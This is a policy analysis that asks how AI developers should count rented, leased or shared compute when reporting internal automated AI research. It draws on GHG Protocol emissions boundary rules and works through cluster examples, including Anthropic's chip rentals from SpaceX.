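# Whose compute does an AI developer report? Greenhouse gas boundary rules as a model

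## The compute figure and the emissions rules compared with it

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do. The usual units are operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs) and chip-hours (one AI chip of a stated type running for one hour). AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use compute for training new models, inference (running trained models) and research. Their own AI systems now do a growing part of that research by writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. Internal automated research is the AI research and development that these systems do inside the company, including the experiments they launch. Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), a Chinese news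 report on figures that Anthropic released.

AI systems that help to build their successors could bring dangerous capabilities sooner and leave fewer people watching the work. Several groups have therefore proposed that developers report how much compute goes into this work. But much of a developer's compute runs on chips that someone else owns, finances or operates, so a reporting rule has to specify whose compute the developer reports. Companies that report greenhouse gas (GHG) emissions have faced the same question since 2001, and most of them follow the rules of one body, GHG Protocol.

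### Two figures for automated research

The fullest proposal is *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which sets out fourteen metrics, two of them about compute. Metric 12, the distribution of compute usage, is the amount of compute, in FLOP, that a developer uses for each of its main activities. These include pre-training, mid-training and post-training (the successive stages of making a model), evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and external deployment. Internal inference is running models for the developer's own use, such as coding and research agents, while external deployment is running them for customers.

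Metric 12 relies on the fact that an AI agent uses inference whenever it works, so internal inference rises if agents take over tasks from human researchers. It also rises when a company merely grows, so Chan and colleagues would compare it with external deployment. Suppose a developer's internal inference rises from 10 to 20 units in a year. If its external deployment also doubles, from 40 to 80 units, the company has doubled in size and the ratio of internal to external inference shows no sign of automation. If external deployment stays at 40, the ratio doubles, and automation becomes a likely explanation.

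Metric 12 does not exactly match internal automated research. When an agent designs and launches an experiment, the agent's running time counts as internal inference, but the experiment counts as experimentation, as do experiments designed by people. A developer could therefore report every category correctly, and readers still could not tell how much compute its AI systems had directed.

Metric 13, the capital share of AI research spending, is a percentage:

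capital share = (compute costs for R&D activities ÷ total R&D expenditure, including labour, compute and other costs) × 100

A developer that spends $600 million on research compute, $300 million on research staff and $100 million on everything else has a capital share of 60 percent. As machines take over work from people, money should move from salaries to compute, and the percentage should rise. Chan and colleagues rate this metric highly feasible because companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes, and tax law provides standard definitions of research.

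Chan and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in these measures. A breakthrough in efficiency lets a developer do the same work with less compute, so internal inference could fall while automation advances. Market conditions and investors' demands also shift the balance between internal and external inference. Two developers that work differently may put the same job in different categories, which would make their figures incomparable. The capital share can rise because a developer paid for a bigger training run, because chip prices changed, or because it wasted compute. Companies would also collect the numbers themselves, and a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention.

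Secrecy is another obstacle, because compute figures reveal a developer's resources to its competitors. Many developers stopped disclosing even their pre-training compute in 2024. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments build systems for reporting both metrics confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Using totals would make the ownership question more important, because the total would be too high if two companies counted the same chip.

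Chan and colleagues give no such rule. Metric 12 covers compute "used by frontier AI companies", but they do not say what use means when several companies are involved in one cluster. Metric 13 is based on costs, which may not track use at all. If an investor supplied half the research compute of the developer with the 60 percent capital share, and no cost appeared on the developer's books, its compute costs would fall to $300 million, its total spending to $700 million and its capital share to about 43 percent, even though the agents would be doing the same work as before.

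### What the other proposals ask for

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report the proportion of internal inference that goes to models doing privileged work inside the developer, such as AI research, evaluation or producing training data. The proportion could be measured in FLOP, GPU-hours (chip-hours on the most common kind of AI chip) or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and would be averaged over the month before publication. This figure is not among their four top-priority disclosures, and they warn that a visible shift of compute towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own automation.

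Laws in California and New York already require large developers to assess and report the risks of using their own models internally. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) wrote a guide to such reports, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The evidence they suggest includes a comparison of the compute used for experiments that AI models designed and coded with the compute used for those that humans designed and coded. This comparison provides information that Metric 12 lacks. They also suggest comparing inference spending on research models with the salaries of human researchers.

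In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) ask for the same ratio of AI-designed to human-designed experiments, along with a breakdown of each company's compute across training, other research and commercial inference. They want companies to publish these figures voluntarily and advise against a legal mandate. The choice of audience matters for the boundary because a regulator who receives a confidential report can ask which clusters it covers, while a reader of a public figure has only the figure and any definition published with it.

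None of these proposals includes a rule on whose chips count toward its compute items. Dean and Larsen (2026) come closer in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Their plan, from November 2026, has each company log all the compute it uses, in GPU-hours, with details of each workload, and they discuss separately which compute is in scope. They think additional auditing measures could limit the error in such a system to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to cheat.

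Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. 吕 reported that in a sample week in July, about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety research, or about 12 percent counting only AI-driven research. So at least one developer can separate AI-driven research from the rest in its records, which is good evidence that the figure is feasible. Both numbers are percentages, though, so they depend on what the company includes in the total.

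### One cluster and four companies

Suppose a developer runs its research agents on a cluster of 10,000 chips. An investor owns the chips through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up to own and finance one set of assets. A lender financed most of the purchase price. A cloud firm houses the chips, powers them and keeps them running. The developer decides what work the chips do, and its agents use them around the clock for a 30-day month, for a total of 7.2 million chip-hours. The developer also owns 10,000 other chips, which it uses to serve paying customers for another 7.2 million chip-hours.

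The developer would report 14.4 million chip-hours, half of them for internal automated research, if it counted the compute it uses, but 7.2 million, with none for that research, if it counted only the compute on chips it owns. Both reports would be true, and they differ by far more than the 6 percent error margin.

The other companies also have claims to the cluster, since the investor's vehicle owns the chips, the cloud firm runs them, and the lender may be able to seize them if the borrower defaults. An industry total would include the 7.2 million research chip-hours three times if the developer counted by use, the vehicle by ownership and the cloud firm by operation. It would omit them if each of the three decided that the cluster belonged to one of the others.

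Pacing proposals would make it matter in practice which compute counts as a developer's. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, includes the option of temporarily halting improvements to frontier models, which a government might enforce by requiring companies to use all of their compute for inference. If "their compute" excluded an investor's cluster, a developer that trained its models on that cluster and used its own chips only to serve customers would comply without changing anything.

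A rule that counted owned chips could also overstate a developer's compute. It would credit Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory with a great deal of compute that others use. Their parent companies own roughly a third of the world's AI compute, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* by the research organisation Epoch AI, but they divide it among frontier AI, cloud customers and other internal uses. Epoch AI could not establish that the two laboratories use even half of it.

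Use-based counting, which attributes compute to whoever decides what work runs on it, gives the sensible answer for the 10,000-chip cluster. It is less clear whether an outsider could check that answer. The developer knows what it ran, but other parties have the ownership records, the loan agreement and the electricity meter. Emissions reporting has also had to deal with evidence scattered in this way, which is one reason to look at its rules before writing new ones.

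### The two steps of the GHG Protocol

GHG Protocol, founded in 1998, is a partnership of businesses, non-governmental organisations and governments convened by the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. It published its main text, the Corporate Standard, in 2001 and a revised edition in 2004 (GHG Protocol, *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan*, 2026). The standard is voluntary, but lawmakers and standard-setters have built on it. IFRS S2, an international standard for climate disclosure, requires companies to report emissions in accordance with it, and more than 40 jurisdictions are adopting IFRS S2 or have proposed to. Partly because of such rules, more companies now obtain assurance on their emissions figures, meaning that an independent professional checks the figures and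 states an opinion on them.

A company that follows the standard works in two steps. It first draws its organizational boundary, the set of entities and operations whose emissions it treats as its own. To do this it picks a consolidation approach and applies it throughout. The 2004 text offers three:

- Under operational control, a company counts all the emissions of an operation if it has the authority to set and carry out that operation's policies.
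- Under financial control, a company counts all the emissions of an operation if it directs the operation's financial and operating policies to gain economic benefit.
- Under equity share, a company counts a percentage of an operation's emissions equal to its ownership interest.

The company then sorts its emissions into scopes. Scope 1 is emissions from its own sources, scope 2 is those from the energy it buys, and scope 3 is those from the rest of its value chain, meaning its suppliers, customers and investments. The GHG Protocol calls this step setting "operational boundaries", which has little to do with operational control despite the similar name.

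The order matters because the boundary determines what each scope contains. Suppose a company owns 40 percent of a power plant that emits 100,000 tonnes a year, and a partner owns the other 60 percent and has both operational and financial control. Under equity share, the company counts 40,000 tonnes in its scope 1. Under either form of control, it counts none in scope 1, and the emissions from its stake move to scope 3 as an investment. Since the 2004 text lets each company choose, the company could use equity share while its partner used control, and their scope 1 figures would total 140,000 tonnes, 40,000 more than the plant emitted. The standard requires each company to disclose its approach, so a careful reader can find the overlap.

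The two steps determine which emissions belong to a company and how closely they are tied to it. They do not record what the emissions were for, which hardly matters for the climate because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whatever the company was making. For compute, purpose is essential. An hour of chip time spent on automated research uses the same hardware as an hour spent answering customers, but the two mean quite different things to someone watching for automation. A compute rule based on the emissions model would therefore still need categories like those of Metric 12.

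### The text in force and the drafts

The 2004 edition is still the latest, and companies may use any of its three approaches. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions* (2025), a progress update, describes a technical working group's draft revision, which would drop equity share, recommend financial control, and keep operational control as an alternative. The draft would also tie financial control to a company's consolidated accounts, the financial statements that combine a parent company with the businesses it controls. GHG Protocol warns that all of this may change.

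GHG Protocol has already delayed its timetable. In December 2025 it expected to consult the public on a full draft in mid-2026 and to publish by the end of 2027. It had also agreed to develop its standards jointly with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and fitting in ISO's procedures took more time. The joint standard will merge the Corporate Standard, GHG Protocol's separate texts on scopes 2 and 3, and ISO 14064-1, ISO's own standard for company emissions (GHG Protocol, 2026). Under the plan of July 2026, public consultation comes in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the fourth quarter of 2028. Both dates are estimates, and GHG Protocol notes that pilot testing, if it decides to hold any, would push them back.

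Anyone who models a compute rule on the GHG Protocol before the end of 2028 will therefore be copying a standard that is still under revision. A rule that adopted "the GHG Protocol approach" today would let a developer choose among three boundaries. If the drafts survive consultation, the same wording would allow only two a couple of years later. A developer that had reported its compute by equity share would then have to redraw its boundary and restate its earlier figures to make them comparable with the new ones. A legislator can avoid this by writing the chosen test into the rule itself.

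## Operational control and rented cloud clusters

Operational control is a natural first candidate for a compute rule because it depends on who runs an operation, not who owns it. A developer could not reduce its reported compute simply by renting chips. But several companies help run a rented cluster, and the definition of operational control, which would determine which of them has control, is under revision.

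### The 2004 definition and the draft

Under the 2004 text, a company has operational control over an operation if it or a subsidiary has "full authority to introduce and implement its operating policies" there. GHG Protocol matched this definition to the existing practice of many companies, which reported emissions from the facilities for which they held the operating licence. The idea also comes partly from environmental, health and safety reporting, which companies usually do one facility at a time.

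The 2001 edition offered only equity share and a single kind of control, expressed in accounting terms. Users wanted to separate control through an operating licence from control through a majority of votes, according to the slides in GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 2, Meeting #7* (2025). The 2004 edition therefore split control into operational and financial. Its drafters expected a facility's operator to have full authority over it in all but very rare cases. That assumption is fair for a refinery, where one company usually holds the permit, writes the safety rules and can shut the plant down, but poor for a data centre running many other companies' work.

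The December 2025 draft drops "full authority". A company would have operational control if it had, directly or indirectly, the "power or practical ability to direct or implement" an operation's policies, processes or daily activities, particularly those that affect its emissions. Legal ownership and formal authority would make no difference. If several parties were involved, the one with the greatest power or practical ability would have operational control. The draft also allows control over a contractual arrangement, so a company could in principle control a cloud contract without controlling the building.

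This wording is not final, but GHG Protocol (2026) reported in March that about four-fifths of the 16 boundaries subgroup members who answered a survey supported it, most of them with minor changes. Members also wanted criteria for deciding which party has the greatest power, and those criteria matter most for a cluster.

### One cluster, two operations

In the cluster described earlier, an investor's special-purpose vehicle owns 10,000 chips, a cloud firm houses and runs them, and a developer uses them around the clock. To apply the test, one has to list the decisions that somebody makes about the cluster and see who makes each. The usual division of work looks like this:

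| Decision | Who makes it | Effect on emissions | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply and cooling | Cloud firm | Large | Little, unless the power fails |
| Hardware maintenance | Cloud firm | Small | Small, through delays when chips break |
| Job scheduling | Developer, within the capacity it rents | Moderate, since busy chips draw more power | Large |
| Handling of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | Developer | Almost none | Large |
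| Choice of experiments | Developer, partly through its AI agents | Indirect | Decisive |

The investor's vehicle and the lender make none of these decisions, so neither has operational control. Whether the cloud firm or the developer has it depends on what "operation" means.

If the operation is the data centre, the cloud firm has control. It chose the site, signed the electricity contract and sets the rules for the building. The December 2025 draft strengthens the cloud firm's claim by singling out policies that affect emissions, and one suggestion from the subgroup was that whoever holds the contract with the energy supplier may have the most influence. The developer has some influence, because an idle cluster uses much less electricity than a full one. But the cloud firm has the better claim to control over emissions, because the developer cannot decide whether the electricity comes from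 a wind farm or a gas turbine.

If the operation is the research, the developer clearly has control, because the cloud firm does not choose the experiments and may not know what they are.

A law that adopted "operational control" for compute without specifying which operation would therefore allow both readings. Under the data-centre reading, the developer would report no automated research, as it would if it counted only the chips it owns. The cloud firm, which may do no AI research, would report the cluster's compute instead.

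### Hired operators

In May 2025, the boundaries subgroup of GHG Protocol's working group discussed several hypothetical cases, including one that is close to a cloud contract. Entity X owns a facility and pays a contractor, OperateCo, to run it day to day, but Entity X sets the environmental and operating policies. The 2004 text leaves it unclear which of them should report, because OperateCo is the "operator" in the ordinary sense but Entity X has the authority.

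Members favoured having the owner, Entity X, report the emissions. One argued that OperateCo was merely an agent following instructions for the owner's benefit, and another wanted to add "on behalf of" to the definition. Nobody objected when GHG Protocol staff proposed that the owner should report, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 2, Meeting #7* (2025). However, one member pointed out that a contractor can still affect emissions, for instance by adjusting the heating.

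Being called the operator does not by itself give a company operational control. In an example in the March 2026 slides, a company is the appointed operator of a business in which it owns no shares. This operator does have operational control, and it counts all 100,000 tonnes of the business's emissions. That is consistent with the OperateCo example only if the operator in the March example sets the policies and OperateCo does not.

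A leased ship is an even better comparison for a dedicated cluster. Company A leases a ship built to its specifications, uses it only for its own goods, and decides where and when it delivers them. CaptainCo supplies the captain and crew, holds the operating licence, and may have some control over the speed. Company A had left the ship's emissions out of its report because it did not physically operate the ship. The minutes record only one member's view, which was that Company A should count the emissions because the captain followed its instructions. Operational control was originally based on who held the operating licence, and on that basis CaptainCo would have it.

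A developer that rents a whole cluster is in much the same position as Company A. It decides what the chips work on, and the cloud firm keeps them running. The comparison is weaker for the building, because a cloud firm does not take a customer's orders about cooling or power contracts the way OperateCo takes orders from Entity X. So the cases give good support for assigning the research to the developer, but much less for assigning the data centre's emissions to it. The subgroup only discussed these cases, however, and adopted no formal outcome.

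Delegation was still a worry more than a year later. In July 2026, a member of the full working group said the best remedy for underreporting might be clearer guidance on how to assess operational control when a company can delegate its responsibilities. GHG Protocol had by then proposed a more complicated remedy, a separate add-on report.

### How landlords, cloud firms and tenants divide emissions today

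GHG Protocol's Scope 2 Guidance, which the May 2025 slides quote, treats a tenant as having operational control of the space it leases unless otherwise noted. A tenant that uses the operational control approach must report in scope 2 the energy it buys for that space. It may exclude that energy only if it can show that it lacks operational control, and it must document and justify the exclusion. The landlord usually controls a boiler in the basement, so the tenant reports heat from it as purchased energy.

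These rules work fairly well for colocation, in which a company puts its own machines in another firm's data centre, but badly for cloud computing, because a cloud customer buys a service and may not know which building its jobs ran in. The cloud firm usually reports its data centres' electricity as its own, and the customer counts its share under purchased services in scope 3. Two developers running the same workloads on identical chips can therefore report the same amount of electricity in different scopes because one has a colocation contract and the other a cloud contract.

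The European Union has a simpler rule for leases in the reporting standards that the European Commission adopted in July 2026. The company using a leased asset reports the asset's impacts as part of its own operations, and the owner reports them as part of its value chain. The standards give the example of a leased factory, where the tenant uses the energy and causes the pollution (GHG Protocol (2026)). This rule is the closest that emissions reporting comes to attributing a cluster to the company that uses it, but it applies only if a cloud contract counts as a lease, which is an accounting question.

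GHG Protocol has not yet written specific guidance for data centres. Several members asked to discuss them separately in May 2025, and the list of planned work in March 2026 included guidance on colocation. In July a member asked how to treat an asset with an owner, a lease-holder and an end user, roles that roughly match those of the investor's vehicle, the cloud firm and the developer. The staff replied that they would look at such cases once the group had agreed on a general approach to leases, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Full TWG, Meeting #7* (2026). Leased assets were on the agenda again in August.

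### A test based on the workload

The alternative is to keep the structure of the December 2025 draft but change what the company must control. A compute version could say that a developer has operational control over compute if it has the power or practical ability, directly or indirectly, to decide which jobs run on the chips, whoever owns, houses or powers them. In effect, this rule would count compute by use but keep the term "operational control".

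The draft provides the best argument for the change. In determining who has control, it gives special weight to decisions that affect emissions, which are what companies report. For automated research, the matching decisions are which experiments to run and how many chips to give them. A rule that kept the emissions wording would assign research compute according to who bought the electricity, which has no bearing on how fast AI systems are automating research.

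Responsibility for emissions is another reason to have developers report rented compute. At the July 2026 meeting, one member wanted emissions assigned to the party able to reduce them. For automated research, that party is the developer, which can stop one line of experiments and continue another. A cloud firm could do little more than switch off the machines or end the contract. Another member worried that companies could lower their reported emissions, without changing their actual emissions, by leasing assets they used to own. A workload test would prevent this for compute, since a developer would count the same job whether it ran on owned or rented chips.

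The records also exist. Anthropic has built a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns workloads to chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across its cloud suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes this software, based on the prospectus for the company's share offering. Amazon can know what Anthropic rents from it, but only Anthropic has a view across all of its suppliers.

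One objection to the workload test is that authority over a job can be split. In March 2026 a subgroup member gave an example in which one party sets policies and another manages daily activities, and asked for a clearer definition. The staff answered that all the parties must use the same consolidation approach to avoid double counting or omissions, and that the sentence about the greatest power was meant to remove ambiguity (GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 2, Meeting #12* (2026)). That answer is incomplete because the draft does not rank the policies, processes, daily activities and emissions-related decisions it lists. One company could have the greatest power over policies and another over daily activities.

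Australia's emissions law has a tie-breaking procedure that could help. Control goes to the party with the greatest authority. If authority is equal, it goes to the party with the greatest financial interest, and if that doesn't settle it, to the party they name in a written agreement. Using the financial step for compute would be a mistake because it would bring back the question of ownership, which the workload test avoids. A written agreement would be more useful. Two developers running a joint research project on one cluster could agree in advance who reports which jobs, and a regulator could check that their reports together covered every job.

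Split authority is a smaller problem within a single developer's supply chain. A cloud firm can limit how many chips a developer gets or forbid certain uses, but it can't choose the developer's next experiment. If an AI agent makes that choice, it still counts as the developer's, because the developer runs the agent and can stop it. The word "indirectly" would cover a developer that hired a contractor to submit its jobs.

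Another objection is that the cloud firm measures the electricity and sends the bill, while the developer's account of what ran on the chips comes from its own logs. Some respondents to GHG Protocol's survey wanted control to follow responsibility for the utility bill, which would at least give an auditor a document to inspect. In March 2026, a subgroup member made a related complaint that operational control is hard to demonstrate without something like proof of ownership.

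This is a good reason to collect evidence from the cloud firm, but a weak reason to make that firm the reporting company. Suppose the developer reports 5 million chip-hours on the rented cluster and the cloud firm's invoice shows 7.2 million. The auditor can then ask about the other 2.2 million, which might be idle time or unreported work. But the invoice doesn't show how much of the total was automated research. A developer that reported all 7.2 million but described half of its research as customer service would still match the invoice, so the auditor needs other evidence of what the chip-hours were used for.

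The third difficulty is that managed services blur who schedules the work. In an ordinary rental, the developer assigns jobs to particular machines, but a managed service can do this for it. For example, a developer may ask the cloud firm to find the best settings for a model, and the firm's software then launches 400 short training runs and chooses the chips and the order. The developer didn't schedule those runs, but it set the goal and the budget and could have cancelled them, so a workload test should count them as the developer's. The rule therefore has to refer to whoever commissioned the work, not to the firm whose software placed it on a machine.

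The test is harder to apply when a cloud firm sells access to a developer's model. The developer supplied the weights, the cloud firm's software handles each request, and the customers decide what to ask. This use is not internal research, but how it is counted can still distort a measure of automation. Suppose a developer has 20 units of internal inference and 80 units of external deployment, 40 of which run on cloud firms' own platforms. The ratio of internal to external inference is 0.25 if the developer counts all 80 external units and 0.5 if it leaves out the 40 it does not schedule. A reader might mistake the higher ratio for evidence of automation. The rule would have to specify whether developers count those 40 units, and either choice would work as long as every developer followed it.

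### Colocation, short rentals and idle chips

Colocation is easier to handle for compute than for emissions. If the developer owns the 10,000 chips and rents only space, power and cooling, it controls both the machines and the jobs. For emissions, the landlord and the tenant can still dispute who reports the building's overhead, such as the 2 megawatts a cooling plant might draw on top of the chips' 10. GHG Protocol's members have leaned in different directions on similar questions. In May 2025 several thought that an office tenant should include the heating of its space even though the landlord ran the central system. The options for leases that the staff presented in July 2026 set aside services that the landlord manages, with heating as the example. Cooling adds no chip-hours, so this question doesn't arise for compute, and the developer directed all 7.2 million chip-hours that the chips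 ran.

Some arrangements only look like colocation. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will provide the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the compute from them for $125.2 billion in rent over five years, before interest. Forlini described the programme as essentially Anthropic setting up its own data centres, but under the data-centre reading the partners would operate the sites and Anthropic would report nothing for them. A workload test would give the same result whether the sites were called Anthropic's data centres or its suppliers'.

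Operational control is also hard to apply to on-demand capacity, which customers rent by the hour or minute. The company that controls an operation counts 100 percent of it, but if a chip runs a developer's experiment for 9 hours of the day and a bank's software for the other 15, neither customer controls the chip for the whole day. Treating each job as the operation solves this, because the developer then counts 9 chip-hours and the bank counts 15.

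A rule that covered only long contracts would miss a great deal of the compute that developers rent. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analyst newsletter about Anthropic's revised prospectus, reports $5.0 billion of short-term compute in a single quarter. Anthropic buys this compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity.

Reserved capacity raises the opposite problem, because the developer may control chips it isn't using. If it reserves 10,000 chips for a 30-day month and runs jobs on 6,000, it uses 4.32 million chip-hours and leaves 2.88 million idle. The idle chips still matter for emissions because they draw some electricity, but they perform no operations, and they add no chip-hours if a chip-hour means an hour of a chip running. However, the developer has the power to use them at any time, and the December 2025 draft refers to having power, not to exercising it,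 so a literal reading would count all 7.2 million chip-hours.

It would be better to report idle hours separately from the hours used, because adding them to the total would overstate how much research took place, and omitting them would hide how quickly research could expand. Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure, by Forlini's account. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's customers can leave at any time. If sales fell, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of the capacity, and it could give the spare chips to its research agents at little extra cost. Internal automated research could then jump within days, without new contracts or chips. With a figure for idle reserved capacity, a regulator would at least know that this was possible.

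If the cloud firm has the right to resell unused hours, the developer loses control of them when another customer's job starts. That customer should count those hours, and the developer should remove them from its idle total.

### Anthropic's chips at SpaceX

Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX, a direct competitor that develops the Grok models and owns two large data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. In May 2026 the companies signed agreements that gave Anthropic capacity at both. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and either company could end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. These terms come from SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted on a blog by Willison (2026), a software developer. Over the full term the payments would come to nearly $45 billion.

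The arrangement has since grown. In September, IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, reported a maximum of $84.5 billion. By October, Forlini reported, a series of deals gave Anthropic access to as much as $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, all on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns.

The two sites show the problem with a rule that assigns a whole data centre to one company. SpaceX had trouble connecting the first Colossus to its other data centres because of signal delays and mismatched chips, according to a Bloomberg account summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that SpaceX gave Anthropic the use of the entire site. A rule could at least name one company as the user there. But when SpaceX filed its prospectus,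 it was using Colossus II both to train Grok 5 and to provide capacity to Anthropic.

In a hypothetical 30-day month, a shared site uses 60,000 of its 100,000 chips to run Anthropic's jobs and the other 40,000 to train Grok. Under the data-centre reading, SpaceX would report 72 million chip-hours and Anthropic none. SpaceX would appear to be doing far more AI development than it was, because its total would include work on its rival's models. Under the workload test, Anthropic would report 43.2 million chip-hours and SpaceX 28.8 million. Both methods give the same total, but only the workload test assigns the chip-hours to the company that used them.

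SpaceX's right to end the contract does not change this. Members of GHG Protocol's working group have asked for guidance on such removal rights. The right gives SpaceX considerable power, but it does not let SpaceX decide what the tenant does while the contract lasts. Anthropic's prospectus describes a similar risk with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which could put their own compute needs first. That would reduce Anthropic's compute without letting the supplier direct how Anthropic uses the rest.

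The notice period does mean that control could change hands mid-year, though the later agreements push back the first possible exit. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either company can give notice on one agreement from January 2027 and on the other from March, so the first could end by early April and the second by the end of May. If the first ended in April, SpaceX could use the same chips to train Grok for the rest of the year. A report based on who controlled the cluster on 31 December would then attribute the whole year's compute to SpaceX, including about three months of Anthropic's work. When a member of GHG Protocol's subgroup raised mid-year changes of control in March 2026, the subgroup had not yet discussed them. Compute reports can avoid this misattribution by dating every chip-hour and assigning it to whoever directed the job at the time.

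A supplier that competes with the developer can also help check the developer's report. SpaceX has its own record of the capacity it supplied and little reason to help Anthropic understate its use, so a regulator could compare the two companies' figures in confidence. Outsiders could not make the same check from the published contract price, because they would have to assume an hourly rate. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $1.25 billion would buy 500 million chip-hours a month, and at $5 it would buy 250 million. They also could not tell from the price how many of those hours Anthropic left idle or spent on research. But requiring SpaceX to certify the purpose of each job would give a competitor sensitive information. Anthropic already warns investors that its main cloud suppliers, who compete with it, could gain insight into its business and compute needs. The supplier should therefore confirm only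 the number of chips, their type and the hours it made them available.

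## Financial control, leases and subsidiaries

Financial control is an attractive test for a compute rule because it relies on the developer's accounts, which an auditor already checks, whereas a workload test relies on the developer's own logs of which jobs ran where. But accounts record assets, debts and costs, and a developer that rents its chips may have few of those chips on its books.

### From a control test to the consolidated accounts

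Under the 2004 definition, a company has financial control of an operation if it directs the operation's policies to gain economic benefit. This puts economic substance above legal ownership, so a company can have financial control with less than half of the shares. Accountants use a similar test, but a company could in principle reach different answers for its accounts and its emissions.

The December 2025 draft removes that possibility by tying financial control to the consolidated accounts, and GHG Protocol would set no criteria of its own.

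To consolidate a subsidiary, a parent company adds all of the subsidiary's assets, debts, revenue and costs to its own and cancels out any dealings between the two. If other shareholders own part of the subsidiary, the accounts show their part as a minority interest. Suppose a developer controls and owns 70 percent of a company whose chips run for 1 million chip-hours. Under the draft's approach, the developer would count the full 1 million. The draft also recommends that the developer separately disclose the split, here 700,000 chip-hours for its own interest and 300,000 for the minority interest.

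Shares and votes do not always show who controls a company. US accounting rules therefore have a category called the variable interest entity, which includes companies whose shareholders have put in too little money to support the business. Another company must consolidate such an entity, even without owning any of its shares, if it directs the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and could bear significant losses or receive significant benefits from the entity. US standard-setters introduced this rule in 2003, after the energy company Enron used such entities to keep debt out of its accounts. International standards have no separate category, but control under them also depends on power and exposure to gains and losses.

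Because the draft follows each company's own accounting standard, the same group of companies could have different boundaries in different countries. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group* (2026), the slides for the July meeting, gives the example of investment funds, which usually record the companies they control at market value instead of consolidating them. Suppose a conglomerate owns a fund that controls an AI developer. Under international rules, the conglomerate consolidates everything the fund controls, so its figure would include the developer's compute. Under US rules, the conglomerate keeps the fund's accounting treatment, so the developer would appear only as an investment. In the July poll, 26 of 38 members thought the definition sufficient for investment funds, and the other 12 abstained.

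### When a compute contract is a lease

Consolidation determines which companies are in the boundary. For rented chips, the accounting depends on whether the contract is a lease or a service. The international standard, IFRS 16, and the US standard, ASC 842, use nearly the same test. A contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control of an identified asset for a period of time. Control requires the right to almost all the economic benefits of using the asset and the right to decide how and for what purpose to use it.

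If the contract is a lease, the customer puts a "right-of-use asset" on its balance sheet, along with a debt for the rent it owes. If it is for a service, the customer records only a cost as it uses the service.

Many cloud contracts fail the test because there is no identified asset. A cloud firm may promise 10,000 chips of a certain type while keeping the right to swap them for others. If the firm could make the swap in practice and would gain from it, the customer has no lease. A share of a larger pool of chips usually isn't a lease either, unless the share is physically separate or makes up nearly the whole pool. A contract for a cluster in its own hall that the cloud firm can't easily replace is much more likely to be a lease, since the developer decides what the chips do.

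Both standards also let a customer leave leases of up to 12 months off its balance sheet. IFRS 16 has a further exemption for cheap items such as office equipment, but that exemption would not matter for a cluster.

GHG Protocol's existing guidance on leased assets, an appendix to the Corporate Standard, dates from 2006. It distinguishes a finance lease, which gives the customer most of the risks and rewards of owning the asset, from an operating lease, which is closer to an ordinary rental. A company that uses financial control counts emissions from finance leases in scopes 1 and 2 and those from operating leases in scope 3. A company that uses operational control normally counts both in scopes 1 and 2. These categories no longer match accounting rules. Since 2019, the international accounting standard has dropped the distinction for customers, and the US standard has kept the labels but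 put both kinds of lease on the balance sheet.

### The three options of July 2026

In July 2026, GHG Protocol's working group considered three replacements:

- Option A follows the balance sheet. A company that records the asset there reports its emissions in scopes 1 and 2.
- Option B follows the right of use. The company with that right reports the emissions in scopes 1 and 2, even if an exemption keeps the lease off its balance sheet.
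- Option C uses the balance sheet for companies that have chosen financial control, and the right of use for those that have chosen operational control.

The developer's agents use 7.2 million chip-hours in a month on the 10,000-chip cluster. The table shows how many of those chip-hours, in millions, the developer would count as its own under these rules.

| Contract for the cluster | 2006 guidance, financial control | Option A | Option B |
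|---|---|---|---|
| Finance lease of specific chips, five years | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Operating lease of specific chips, two years | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Lease of specific chips, eleven months, off the balance sheet | 0 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Cloud service with interchangeable chips | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Option C would give the same result as Option A or Option B, depending on the developer's consolidation approach. A workload test would give 7.2 million in every row.

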